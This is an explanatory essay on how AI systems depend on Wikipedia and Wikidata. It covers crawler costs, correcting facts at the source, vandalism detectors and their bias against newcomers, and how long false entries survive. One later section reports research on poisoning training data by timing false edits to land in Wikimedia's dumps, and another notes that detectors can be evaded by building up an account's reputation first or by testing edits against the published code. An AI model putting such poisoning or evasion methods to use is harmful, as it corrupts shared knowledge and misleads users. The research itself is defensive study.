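AI companies keep needing fresh Wikipedia text, and Wikipedia needs visitors, some of whom become donors and editors. The companies' crawlers are also expensive to serve. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation by Wikimedia Foundation managers Petrillo and Müller, reports that bots make up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which the Foundation can serve from copies stored nearby. Crawlers visit everything, including obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. Bandwidth use had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

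The Foundation has responded by charging heavy users through Wikimedia Enterprise. The content stays free, and customers pay for faster, more reliable access to it. Google was the first to sign up, in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were also customers. Jimmy Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" of the cost of running the servers. According to Kitson, Wales told AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia had been very successful in signing agreements with tech giants and was starting to block companies that misbehave.

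This gives the Foundation some bargaining power, but not much control over answers. A company that won't pay can still download the free copies, which are older. It can also try to crawl the site in disguise. Petrillo and Müller say some crawlers fake their identity or ignore the site's instructions. They also say large companies don't always know how much they are taking, because several of their teams may be collecting the same data.

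Human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8%, which Wales called "meaningful" but "not a disaster". The Foundation had reported a fall of about that size in October 2025, comparing recent months with the same months of 2024. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, so losing some visits doesn't directly reduce its income, but it does mean fewer people see the requests for donations.

The effect on recruiting contributors may matter more in the long run. Petrillo and Müller describe a cycle in which other companies' products display Wikipedia's content with credit, some users click through to the site, a few of those become contributors, and the contributors keep the content up to date. An assistant that answers without a link breaks this cycle. Someone who hears a wrong date from a smart speaker can't click "edit" as they could on Wikipedia, and may not know that Wikipedia was the source.

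Researchers call this the "paradox of reuse": the more useful Wikipedia is to other services, the less reason people have to visit it. *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research* (Jankowski et al., 2025) still lists its effect as an open question. An 8% fall in visits needn't mean 8% fewer new editors, because many of the lost visits were probably quick look-ups by people who would never have edited. But if recruitment falls, fewer volunteers will be available to catch errors before the companies pass them on.

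### Can people correct the facts at the source?

One reply to Ford and Graham is that companies select facts but seldom write them. In the Jerusalem example, Wikidata's editors decide which value is preferred, and anyone who disagrees can argue with them in public. A correction there also reaches every company that copies the data, so people don't have to complain to each one separately. Ford says she doesn't want to single out Google or Wikidata, since all the major search engines do something similar and their engineers are often trying to do their best.

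People can correct a source only if they know what it is. In August 2016, Google's panel gave Oxford's population without a source. When Ford and Graham clicked on the number, Google displayed it again in larger type, above a link to the Wikipedia article, which had a different and more recent figure. Ford and Graham think Google had probably kept a number from an older version of the article. A reader who went to Wikipedia to correct it would have found nothing wrong there.

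Wikidata is also harder to correct than Wikipedia. Ford and Graham report complaints from Wikipedia editors that contributing to Wikidata takes technical skill and that contributors discuss entries in English. A resident of Jerusalem who reads only Arabic would struggle to join an argument about how to rank Wikidata's statements about the city.

The reply fails when a company's software infers a fact itself. Google's panel wrongly described the computer scientist Ehud Reiter as Israeli. In *Google lies about me*, Reiter (2019) suspects that an algorithm inferred his nationality from his birthplace, Israel. If so, no edit to an outside source would have removed the cause of the mistake, because the birthplace was correct. Reiter wasn't surprised that an algorithm had mishandled an unusual case, but he was frustrated that Google refused to do anything about it. Ford and Graham found that users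 who reported an error in one of Google's panels got no response.

Language models make it harder to separate selecting facts from writing them, because they compose each answer. A chatbot that retrieves Reiter's birthplace could call him Israeli even though none of its sources does. In *Wikidata's Worldview*, Iliadis and Gonzalez (2026) want companies to let researchers examine how the databases behind consumer products classify things. That would help show whether a wrong answer came from a volunteer's edit, an old copy or the company's own software, and therefore who can fix it.

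## Can patrollers and software catch false edits?

The first chance to stop a wrong answer that began with a volunteer's edit is on the wiki. Patrollers can't read every edit, so software scores each one by how likely it is to be harmful, and patrollers start with the highest scores. At a stricter setting, software can also undo the most suspicious edits automatically.

Wikipedia's patrollers have relied for years on software that helps them catch vandalism. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) cites a study which found that when some of these tools went offline, reverts slowed down and vandalised articles got twice as many views. It is much less clear how well software or patrollers catch an edit that is false but looks normal.

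### What vandals do to an entry

Heindorf (2019), in *Vandalism Detection in Crowdsourced Knowledge Bases*, gives three examples of vandalism from Wikidata's entry on Barack Obama. One vandal changed his description to "worst president ever". Another changed his "instance of" value from "human" to "extraterrestrial life", and a third replaced Michelle Obama with "Peter Piper" as his spouse.

A program that looks only at wording can catch many edits like the first. To catch the second, it needs some idea of which facts go together, such as that someone with a spouse and an American political party is unlikely to be an extraterrestrial. If the third vandal had chosen a real woman of about the right age, the program would have needed to know whom Obama married.

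Vandals mostly target famous people, such as politicians, footballers and musicians, and seldom rivers or mountains. But patrollers can't rely on watching only a short list of popular targets, because about 70% of the cases in an early collection of vandalism were the only one in their entry's history.

### Learning from rollbacks

To train a detector, researchers need many edits already marked as harmful or harmless. The first such collection for Wikidata appeared in 2015. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, by Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, describes it as covering about 24 million edits that people made between October 2012 and October 2014. The collection's makers counted an edit as vandalism if somebody had undone it with "rollback", a tool that only administrators and some other trusted users have. This gave 103,205 cases, about 0.4% of the total. When they checked samples by hand,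 86% of the edits marked as vandalism were vandalism, and so were about 1% of the others.

One percent of 24 million edits is 240,000, more than twice the number of marked cases. The collection's makers later extended it to 82 million edits, of which about 198,000 had been rolled back. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) estimates that this larger version leaves about 800,000 cases of vandalism unmarked. Patrollers had undone some of those by methods other than rollback. But Sarabadani and colleagues found that rollback accounted for 63% of the reverts they counted as undoing vandalism, which suggests that patrollers used other methods to undo only about 100,000 of the 800,000.

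If the estimate is right, patrollers undid less than half of the vandalism on Wikidata in those years. The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on about ten cases in a sample of 1,000 edits. The true number could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large, but even half would exceed the total that patrollers rolled back.

In 2016 the same group used the first collection to train a detector called a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into one score. Each tree sorts edits by a series of simple questions. The questions draw on 47 features, 27 of which describe the edit's content, such as the share of capital letters, the longest run of one character, and the share of words that appear on a list of 1,383 offensive English words. One feature detects when someone has misread the instruction "enter a description in English" and typed "English". The other 20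 describe the context, including whether the editor has an account, how many entries they have edited before and, for unregistered users, which country they are in.

Vandals often make several edits in a row, so the researchers also combined the scores of consecutive edits by one person to one entry. The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.991, meaning it had a 99.1% chance of scoring a random harmful edit above a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Wikidata's existing filter, a set of 89 rules written by hand, scored 0.865. The researchers calculated that patrollers could find 98.8% of the vandalism by reading about a tenth of the edits.

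The detector was weaker on statements, the part of an entry that AI systems most often need. Only three of its 47 features described statements, and these simply counted how often editors had used a property or value elsewhere. On a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily, the detector scored 0.575 for names and descriptions but 0.216 for statements and links to other wikis. The gap is partly because vandalism is rarer in statements. Heindorf and colleagues also read a large sample of cases and concluded that vandals who change statements often insert plausible but false facts.

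### ORES and the weight of reputation

The Wikimedia Foundation launched a vandalism detector for Wikidata in October 2015, as part of a scoring service called ORES. Its developers asked Wikidata's editors for typical examples of vandalism and got about thirty patterns, such as changes to a person's gender, date of birth or picture. They trained the model on a random sample of edits from 2015. Sarabadani and colleagues report that the version they tested caught 89% of vandalism while cutting the number of edits patrollers had to review by 98%.

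When the researchers removed information about the editor, the detector's AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.813, and no useful setting caught as much as 75% of the harmful edits.

The researchers also assumed that trusted users edit in good faith when they labeled the training data. About 92% of the 500,000 edits in the sample came from people with special rights on the site, and the researchers marked all of those as harmless, even the ones that other editors had reverted. They had some reason to, since they read 100 reverted edits by such users and found seven damaging mistakes but no vandalism. Still, a model trained this way learns to treat trusted accounts as safe, so it may miss false edits by people like the administrators who took over the Croatian Wikipedia.

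A second check by hand gave ORES a very good result but didn't rule out vandalism that both the software and the patrollers had missed. Among 10,000 edits, the researchers found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 edits with the highest scores. But apart from reverted edits, they read only 100 edits from each lower band of scores, and the lowest band probably contained most of the 10,000. If 1% of that band was vandalism, the chance of finding none in 100 edits would be about 37%.

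The usefulness of a score also depends on the threshold the site sets for a warning. In November 2017, after developers changed ORES's settings on Wikidata, one editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that half their watchlist had turned red. The software had marked the edits "very likely damaging", although they came from trusted users.

### What a trusted user did to the 2017 contest

The 2017 WSDM Cup, a contest attached to a conference on web search and data mining, included a task on detecting vandalism in Wikidata. Ninety-five teams registered for the task, but only five submitted working software. The organisers sent each program a stream of edits in the order people had made them, with no more than 16 unscored at a time, so that it couldn't look far ahead to find out which ones patrollers had reverted.

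The winner, Buffaloberry, used boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It had an AUC of 0.947, and the runner-up had 0.937. Buffaloberry's developers had measured 0.99 in their own tests and couldn't explain the drop (Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017, *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*).

The organisers found that the cause was a single user with an excellent reputation, who ran an automatic editing tool on 19 June 2016 and made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits, which somebody later rolled back. These edits made up almost 12% of those marked as vandalism in the two-month test. Without them, Buffaloberry would have scored 0.988.

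These figures also show how the detectors did on the 1,287 edits alone. The overall AUC is an average over the harmful edits, so if $x$ is Buffaloberry's AUC on that user's edits,

$$0.947 = 0.883\times 0.988 + 0.117\,x$$

which makes $x$ about 0.64. The same calculation for the organisers' copy of ORES gives about 0.50, no better than guessing. Nobody seems to think the user meant any harm. But a long run of small errors from a respected account is the closest thing in this research to the patient kind of campaign that Portland's contractors allegedly ran on Wikipedia, and the detectors hardly noticed it.

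Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. ORES had an AUC of 0.941 in its developers' test but 0.884 in the contest, and the contest's organisers attribute the difference to the data and the method. The developers divided their edits at random into training and test sets, so edits from the same sitting could end up in both, which makes a test easier. The contest trained the programs on older edits and tested them on newer ones, as in real use.

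In 2014 Chun How Tan and colleagues trained software to spot bad contributions to Freebase, Google's former open database. They labeled a new fact as good if it was still there after four weeks and bad if somebody had deleted it by then. In a check of 200 facts, about 89% of these labels were right, but any error that lasted more than four weeks went into the training data as a correct fact. Data on which property an edit concerned helped the software more than all the data on the editor's history. An editor's past success rate was a poor guide to their next contribution, unless the software also considered whether they were editing a subject they knew.

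### How Graph2Text works

The newest detector for Wikidata is Graph2Text, which Trokhymovych and colleagues presented in 2025. It uses a language model to analyze the meaning of an edit, whereas earlier detectors mostly counted characters or checked whether someone had changed a birth date.

First, software compares the entry before and after the edit and lists every insertion, removal and change. Wikidata stores items and properties as code numbers, so the software replaces each number with its English label and adds a word for the type of change. The edit that gave Siri its wrong anthem would become roughly "change: Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito". About 9% of the code numbers in the data had no English label, so the software replaced them with "unknown". New descriptions and names are already text, so they need only the word for the type of change.

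Each piece of text then goes to a version of BERT, a fairly small language model that Google trained on text in about 100 languages. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained it further to distinguish changes that editors had reverted from those they had kept. Because the model was trained on so much text, it may flag "Despacito" as an odd value for an anthem even if no vandal has used it before. If an edit contains several changes, the software averages their scores.

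Finally, a set of boosted decision trees combines the language model's scores with facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account and the time since the previous edit. From these it estimates the probability that somebody will revert the edit. The researchers chose a small language model because it had to keep up with every edit and the Foundation's servers had no graphics processors for such work at the time, which ruled out most large models.

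The researchers used edits that people had made through Wikidata's ordinary interface between September 2021 and September 2023. They trained Graph2Text on about 4.2 million of these edits and tested it on about 645,000 from the last three months. Graph2Text had an AUC of 0.924 and clearly did better than ORES on the same edits. The 2016 detector had a higher AUC, 0.991, but it was tested on a different sample of edits, from a different period and with different labels.

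Reverts are an imperfect record of harm, so the researchers also asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 edits from across the range of scores as "keep", "revert" or "not sure". On the 755 edits that the editor could decide about, Graph2Text's AUC was 0.932. This is good evidence that the model does more than reproduce patrollers' mistakes. But the test depends on one person's judgement and leaves out the quarter of the edits labelled "not sure", which are likely to include subtle falsehoods.

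### How much patrollers would have to read

Trokhymovych and colleagues calculated the patrollers' workload, which AUC doesn't measure. A patroller who read the highest-scoring edits first would have to read 29% of all edits with Graph2Text, and 55% with ORES, to find 99% of the harmful ones.

Editors had reverted 6.2% of the edits in the test data, so a batch of 100,000 such edits would contain 6,200 harmful ones. To catch 99% of these, and miss 62, patrollers would have to read 29,000 edits with Graph2Text or 55,000 with ORES. About one in five of the edits they read would be harmful with Graph2Text, and about one in nine with ORES.

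Patrollers have to read many more edits to find each of the last harmful ones. With Graph2Text, they could find 90% of the harmful edits, or 5,580, by reading 9,000 edits. To find the next 558, they would have to read another 20,000, or about 36 for each additional harmful edit.

This example makes both detectors look better than they would on the live site, because the 6.2% share of harmful edits comes from how the researchers built their sample. They started with every reverted edit but took only five unreverted ones for each, and then removed some of the reverted edits. Harmful edits are much rarer on the live site. Patrollers had rolled back about 0.2% of the 82 million edits in the collection.

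The sampling shouldn't change how often a detector flags a harmless edit, so we can redo the calculation with 0.2%, assuming harmful edits are otherwise similar.

| In 100,000 edits, to find 99% of the harmful ones | Edits to read | Harmful edits found | Harmful share of what patrollers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Text, if 6.2% are harmful | 29,000 | 6,138 | 21% |
| ORES, if 6.2% are harmful | 55,000 | 6,138 | 11% |
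| Graph2Text, if 0.2% are harmful | 24,500 | 198 | 0.8% |
| ORES, if 0.2% are harmful | 52,200 | 198 | 0.4% |

The amount of reading hardly falls, but nearly all of it is now spent on good edits. At ten seconds per edit, a patroller using Graph2Text would spend 68 hours to find 198 bad edits. Few volunteers would do that. They are more likely to read only the highest-scoring edits and skip the rest, where a careful falsehood would probably be.

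### Is Graph2Text in use?

Wikimedia now runs Graph2Text, though mainly for companies. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* records that engineers began hosting the full model on the Foundation's servers in November 2025. Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid data service, had asked for it and wanted to include the scores in its first Wikidata product. Another task, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, added a score to the entries that Enterprise supplies. The score is optional, so if the model doesn't respond in time, the customer gets the entry without one.

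Since July 2026 anyone has been able to follow a live public stream of the scores, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. It is unclear whether patrollers' tools have switched from ORES to these scores. The researchers had said that editors would need to test and discuss the model first. A company could already hold back high-scoring edits until somebody has checked them, but it is not required to.

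The published accuracy figures may not apply exactly to the version now running. Engineers first tested the model with a stored list of labels from 2024 and then changed it to look up current labels. When they did, the scores of three of six sample edits changed. One rose from 0.05 to 0.44, and another fell from 0.73 to 0.54.

### Bias against newcomers

Detectors that rely on reputation are hard on people who don't have one yet. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, measured this by comparing the scores that harmless edits received:

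$$\text{bias ratio}=\frac{\text{average score of harmless edits by unregistered users}}{\text{average score of harmless edits by registered users}}$$

The 47-feature forest had a ratio of 310.7, while a fair detector would have a ratio near 1. In one case, a registered and an unregistered user both added the fact that the German politician Guido Westerwelle had died in Cologne, and the forest gave the unregistered user's edit a score about 900 times as high. Harmless edits that registered users made within an hour of their first edit also scored on average 173 times as high as those of established users.

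The forest had learned a real pattern. In its training data, 9% of edits by unregistered users were vandalism, compared with 0.03% of edits by registered users. But the other 91% of unregistered users' edits were fine, and earlier research had found that newcomers are more likely to leave if software reverts their work. Losing them could make it harder for the site to recruit the patrollers it needs.

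The researchers tried several remedies. One detector, FAIR-S, used 14 features, none of them about the editor. Another, FAIR-E, checked only how the parts of a statement fit together. For example, it could learn that "actor" is a normal value for "occupation", and that something with a citizenship is unlikely to be an instance of "animal". They also tried keeping the old forest and reducing the scores of unregistered users.

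| Detector | Bias ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 47-feature forest | 310.7 | 0.990 |
| ORES | 133.1 | 0.965 |
| Wikidata's hand-written rules | 69.2 | 0.924 |
| 47-feature forest with adjusted scores | 11.8 | 0.976 |
| FAIR-S | 11.9 | 0.963 |
| FAIR-E | 5.6 | 0.865 |

Adjusting the scores worked slightly better than building a new detector, but the researchers note that it makes decisions harder to explain to the people affected. All the low-bias detectors raised more false alarms or missed more vandalism than the original forest. The test covered only statements that link one item to another, so it doesn't show how well the remedies would work on dates or descriptions.

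Patrollers were also biased against unregistered users. An annotator who couldn't see who had made each edit judged 1,103 edits in a sample to be harmless. Patrollers had reverted 145 of these. Unregistered users had made only 126 of the 1,103 harmless edits, but 103 of the 145 that were reverted. If registration had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 17. The sample deliberately included a far higher share of reverted edits than the live site has, so it doesn't show how often patrollers revert harmless edits, but the imbalance is too large to be chance.

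Software and patrollers can reinforce each other's bias. The software sends patrollers to newcomers' edits, they revert some wrongly, and developers train the next detector on the reverts. When the researchers carefully relabelled 1,000 edits by hand, the random forest's bias ratio fell from 310.7 to 143.4. Mistaken labels therefore seem to account for about half of the measured bias, and the rest needs another remedy.

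Graph2Text improves on ORES only moderately here. Trokhymovych and colleagues used a different measure, comparing how often a detector flags each group's edits. ORES flagged unregistered users 5.7 times as often as registered ones, and Graph2Text 4.4 times as often. Between new and experienced account holders, the ratio was 1.37 for ORES and 1.24 for Graph2Text. Some difference is to be expected on this measure because it includes harmful edits, and unregistered users make more of them.

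The researchers also built a version that ignored the editor. It flagged unregistered users only 2.1 times as often, and it was about as accurate as a version that used only information about the edit's author and circumstances. This is a big advance on 2017, when detectors without user information were barely usable. A version that combined both kinds of information was more accurate still, so the researchers kept the editor's details in the final model.

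That choice is unfair, and it can also be exploited. If a clean record lowers an edit's score, somebody who wants to plant a false fact can build one up first. An honest newcomer who corrects the fact may then get a higher score than the person who planted it.

### Falsehoods that nobody noticed

All the main collections of Wikidata edits get their labels from reverts, which limits what we can learn from any detector's score. Suppose someone changes the year in which Bulgaria adopted its anthem from 1964 to 1946, and nobody notices. The edit will be labelled harmless, and a detector that correctly flags it will lose marks for a false alarm. A high AUC therefore shows that a detector is good at predicting what patrollers will revert. It is good evidence that the detector catches obscenities and obvious nonsense, which patrollers recognise, but poor evidence that it catches plausible errors.

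Trokhymovych and colleagues also filtered other difficult cases out of their data. They excluded edits reverted by the person who made them, and edits from "edit wars", in which two sides keep undoing each other's work. Together these made up 57.7% of all reverted edits. Both exclusions make sense for training, because people often undo their own edits while tidying up, and about half of the reverted edits in an edit war are attempts to repair damage. But editors also fight over disputed facts in edit wars, so the test gives little evidence of how the detector would handle a struggle over the capital of Israel.

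Graph2Text doesn't process changes to qualifiers or ranks either. If an editor changed which claim to Jerusalem is ranked as preferred, the detector could classify that edit only by who made it and when.

Its coverage of languages is also uneven. The underlying language model was trained on about 100 languages, while Wikidata has more than 300. If an item has a label only in Arabic, the model receives the word "unknown" instead, so it can't assess whether the item belongs in the statement. Graph2Text outperformed ORES in English and in other languages, but by much more in English, which accounted for only a quarter of the changes to names and descriptions. Vandalism in other languages also lasts longer.

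The researchers published the detector's code and data, and acknowledge that people could use them to design edits that score low enough to get past the detector. They decided that letting the community inspect and improve the system was more important. An organised group can use the published code to test different wordings on its own computer before it edits anything.

### A better test

To measure how well anyone catches subtle falsehoods, researchers would have to establish which edits are false without relying on reverts. They could take a random sample of saved edits, including edits by trusted users and changes to ranks and qualifiers. People who know the subject and the language would check each edit against good sources, without seeing its author, its score or whether anybody had undone it. The researchers could then count how many false edits had scored high enough for a patroller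 to read them, and how many a patroller had fixed.

Such a sample would have to be large. Sarabadani and colleagues thought a representative set of vandalism might require 100,000 to a million edits. Researchers could use fewer if they sampled more heavily from the kinds of statement AI systems use most, such as capitals, offices and dates of death, and gave those edits less weight in the final figures. Smaller studies of this sort are practical. *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026) combined predicted revert risk with hand annotation of more than 1,700 edits to American politicians' Wikipedia pages around the 2024 election.

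A cheaper experiment could use invented edits. For each of several thousand well-sourced facts, researchers would write one correct edit and one plausible false one, such as a date that is off by ten years or a birthplace changed to a neighbouring town. They would run both through the published detector on their own computers, first as if they came from a new account and then as if they came from an old one. If the false edits scored no higher than the correct ones, the detector would be useless against this kind of error. Patrollers could judge the same edits, mixed with ordinary ones, in a copy of their usual review screen.

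Putting the false edits on the live site would test the software and the patrollers together, but companies might copy the edits before anyone removed them.

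## How long do false entries last, and are they copied before repair?

Researchers have found errors that lasted from a few minutes to more than sixteen years. The range is wide partly because some errors are easier to spot than others, and partly because most studies can only count errors that somebody eventually caught.

### Vandalism

Editors undo most crude vandalism within minutes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified reverts on the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by the wording of their edit comments. Half of the reverts came within five minutes of the preceding edit, about two-thirds within an hour, and 90% within a day.

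These times are probably too short, because the researchers assumed that each revert undid only the edit just before it. Their average of 2.5 hours also looks too low. If a tenth of reverts took more than a day, those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average. If one revert in a hundred took 100 days, the average would be over a day.

Trokhymovych and colleagues found that vandalism of names and descriptions on Wikidata lasts more than twice as long in other languages as in English. They give only this ratio, not the actual durations.

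Reverts look much slower in a wider count. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) analysed 467 million reverted edits from all of Wikimedia's wikis. Editors undid 55% within 48 hours but took more than a year to undo 13%. The analysis treats an edit as reverted whenever the page later returns to exactly its earlier text, so it includes harmless cases, such as a maintenance notice added and then removed two years later. The 30 wikis with the highest share of late reverts are all editions of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary, where routine maintenance is a more likely explanation than vandalism.

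### Hoax articles

A hoax article describes a person, place or event that somebody made up. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examines 21,218 hoax articles that English Wikipedia editors had found and deleted. Since November 2007, volunteers have checked each new article, usually within an hour of its creation. The paper measures the time from this check until an editor flagged the article as a hoax.

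Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the check, effectively during the check itself. They found the rest much more slowly, reaching 92% after a day and 96% after a month. About 1%, or roughly 210 articles, lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to survive further. That may be because nobody is assigned to recheck articles, or because only the better hoaxes are left.

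People are not very good at recognising a hoax by reading it. The researchers showed volunteers a hoax next to a real article and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. The volunteers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to trust articles with neat formatting. One article, on an invented "Bicholim conflict", had an official "good article" rating for about five years before it was exposed in 2012.

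Hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, though 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views in total. Low traffic is less reassuring when the readers are AI systems, because an obscure hoax may be the only text a system can find on its subject.

The true lifetimes are probably longer than these figures. Kumar and colleagues could count only hoaxes that editors had caught, and their own detector found others in Wikipedia's old revisions that nobody had noticed. They also left out false facts in otherwise correct articles, because Wikipedia had no way to tag a single fact as false. AI answers often depend on single facts, so this study couldn't measure the lifetimes that matter most here.

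### Citations of retracted papers

The average lifetime of repaired errors leaves out errors that are still there, which are often the longest-lived. Suppose researchers follow five false statements. Editors repair three of them, after 1, 10 and 100 days. The other two are still up when the study ends, 50 and 400 days after they appeared. The repaired statements lasted 37 days on average, but one of the unrepaired ones has already lasted more than ten times as long.

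Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes use of the unfinished cases too. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share of errors $S(t)$ that last longer than time $t$:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of errors still up and under observation just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that editors repair at that time. In the example, the share still up falls to 4/5 after one day and to 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%, after ten days. The error that researchers last saw on day 50 then drops out of the count, which leaves two at day 100. Editors repair one of them, which halves the share to 30%. The median lifetime is therefore 100 days, compared with 10 days if only the repaired errors are counted.

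The method still needs a list of errors that doesn't depend on whether they were repaired. Scientific retractions provide one, because journals announce them and a public database, Retraction Watch, collects them. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this database to find 845 citations on the English Wikipedia that needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the cited paper was retracted, and the other 237 afterwards without a warning in the text. By 24 October 2024, 278 of the 845 were still uncorrected.

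The researchers excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. For the rest, the median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. It was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences, and 2,720 days in the life sciences. One citation was still uncorrected after 16.7 years, when the study ended.

The number of people who had worked on an article made no measurable difference to how quickly editors corrected a citation, which counts against the argument that enough watchers will find any mistake. After RetractionBot, a program that looks for retracted papers, added a notice to an article's list of references, editors corrected the citation at 2.3 times the rate for citations without a notice. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that volunteers will repair an error once they are alerted to it.

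These figures measure how long bad citations last, not how long false statements last. Only about half of the citations were to papers retracted for fraud or error, rather than for reasons such as plagiarism, and a claim can be true even if one paper behind it is unsound. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's text, so the bot's notice alone wasn't enough. That definition suits AI retrieval quite well, because a system that fetches one paragraph may never retrieve the reference list.

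### Known problems in Wikidata

Wikidata has millions of flagged statements that nobody has dealt with. In 2026, Peng and colleagues counted about six million that break a property's rules about what types of thing it can link. They consider it infeasible to fix so many by hand, although a volunteer group has been working on the most troublesome categories since 2023.

Peng and colleagues say that many of the six million violations are correct statements flagged because a rule is incomplete. One example is "Max, notable work, The Mask". Wikidata classes Max as an individual animal, which the rule for "notable work" doesn't allow.

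Some errors are in the categories themselves. In May 2026, following Wikidata's category "film" up through broader categories could lead to "condition". One category along that path was "video recording", which Wikidata defines as a technique. A system that reasons along these links could conclude that every film is a condition. The number of violations measures how much repair work remains, but not how long the violations have existed or how many involve false facts.

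### When a copy preserves an edit

Editors undo most vandalism before anyone makes the next copy. For a rough estimate, suppose vandals make 10,000 edits at random times, editors undo them at the speeds Carlini and colleagues measured, and Wikimedia makes one copy every 30 days. An edit that lasts an hour then has a 1 in 720 chance of being in the copy.

| Time until somebody undoes the edit | Number of edits | Edits in the monthly copy |
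|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 5,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 minutes to 1 hour | 1,800 | Fewer than 3 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 2,200 | 3 to 73 |
| More than 1 day | 1,000 | 33 to 1,000 |

The tenth of the edits that took longest to repair could easily account for most of the vandalism in the copy. The last range is so wide because the published figures don't show how many of those edits lasted for weeks.

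In xcollazo's wider count, 35% of the reverted edits on all wikis were still there when the next calendar month began, so a copy made on the first of the month would probably have included them. But this figure covers every kind of reverted edit, and the share for vandalism is probably much lower.

Carlini and colleagues pointed out that someone could time a false edit so that it was copied before editors undid it. In 2022 Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its software worked through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a particular article. A false edit that was live when the software copied the article would stay in that copy permanently, even if editors undid it within the hour.

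An edit would end up in the copy only if somebody made it before the software copied the article, but too late for editors to undo it first. The researchers estimated how often an edit would meet both conditions, and concluded that 6.5% of English articles could have been poisoned this way.

They calculated this cautiously, counting an edit as too late if the software could already have passed and allowing only one attempt per article. But they chose the best timing with hindsight, which a real attacker couldn't do exactly.

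Repeating the analysis for 35 other languages gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these editions were more exposed than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for languages other than English. For example, the multilingual version of BERT, the language model inside the Graph2Text detector, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

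To avoid harming Wikipedia, the researchers worked only from past copies and the public record of edits. Because they made no edits themselves, they couldn't observe how patrollers would react to a real attack.

They also doubted that anyone would reach such high rates, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks addresses that misuse it. Edit counts support their doubt. Of about seven million articles, 6.5% is about 450,000, and an attacker would have to edit all of them within about a day. The English Wikipedia received only about 174,000 edits of any kind on 15 March 2026, according to xcollazo's data. The estimate is therefore more useful as a measure of how exposed a single article was than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone could poison.

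### How Wikimedia makes copies now

Wikimedia has since changed the schedule and the software. It now makes copies only once a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Wikimedia changed the schedule without warning in January 2026, and some volunteers found out when the copy due on the 20th didn't appear. An attacker now has half as many chances to get an edit into a copy, but each copy remains the latest for about twice as long.

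The new software takes its text from a central table of page content (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*). By February 2026, new edits were reaching this table every hour, and a daily process was checking it for gaps (Wikimedia Phabricator). Each set of files now comes with checksums, which let users confirm that a download is complete and unaltered, but not that the text was accurate when Wikimedia copied it.

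Wikimedia still runs the older software, however. It now advises against using its files of complete page histories, but it still makes the file that holds mainly articles, and its engineers said in early 2026 that they had no plans to stop. That file is a natural choice for training a language model because it leaves out the discussion pages. The 6.5% estimate describes the 2022 system, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for the new software or the new schedule.

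How often Wikimedia copies its data matters less if developers keep using an old copy. Some tools download the copies directly, including Curator, a program from the chip company NVIDIA for preparing training data. Many developers instead use a version that someone else has already cleaned up. In *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly*, Kamali (July 2025) complained that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, dated from 2023. Vandalism in that dataset could still be entering new models two years after it was removed from Wikipedia.

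Derived databases update on their own schedules. DBpedia, an open database built from Wikipedia's infoboxes, publishes a copy every four months, according to Cortés and colleagues. If an infobox contains an error when a copy is made, the error stays in DBpedia until the next copy four months later, even if Wikipedia corrects it sooner. DBpedia doesn't pick up errors that are added and removed between copies.

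### Live retrieval and training compared

It might seem that a company could reduce its exposure to errors by copying less often, since a monthly copy misses nearly all short-lived vandalism. But the few errors it does include last much longer. Suppose an error stays on a wiki for a time $L$, starting at a random moment, and a company replaces its copy at regular intervals of $T$. On average the error will be in $L/T$ copies, and the company will use each copy for a time $T$:

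$$\text{average time in use}=\frac{L}{T}\times T=L$$

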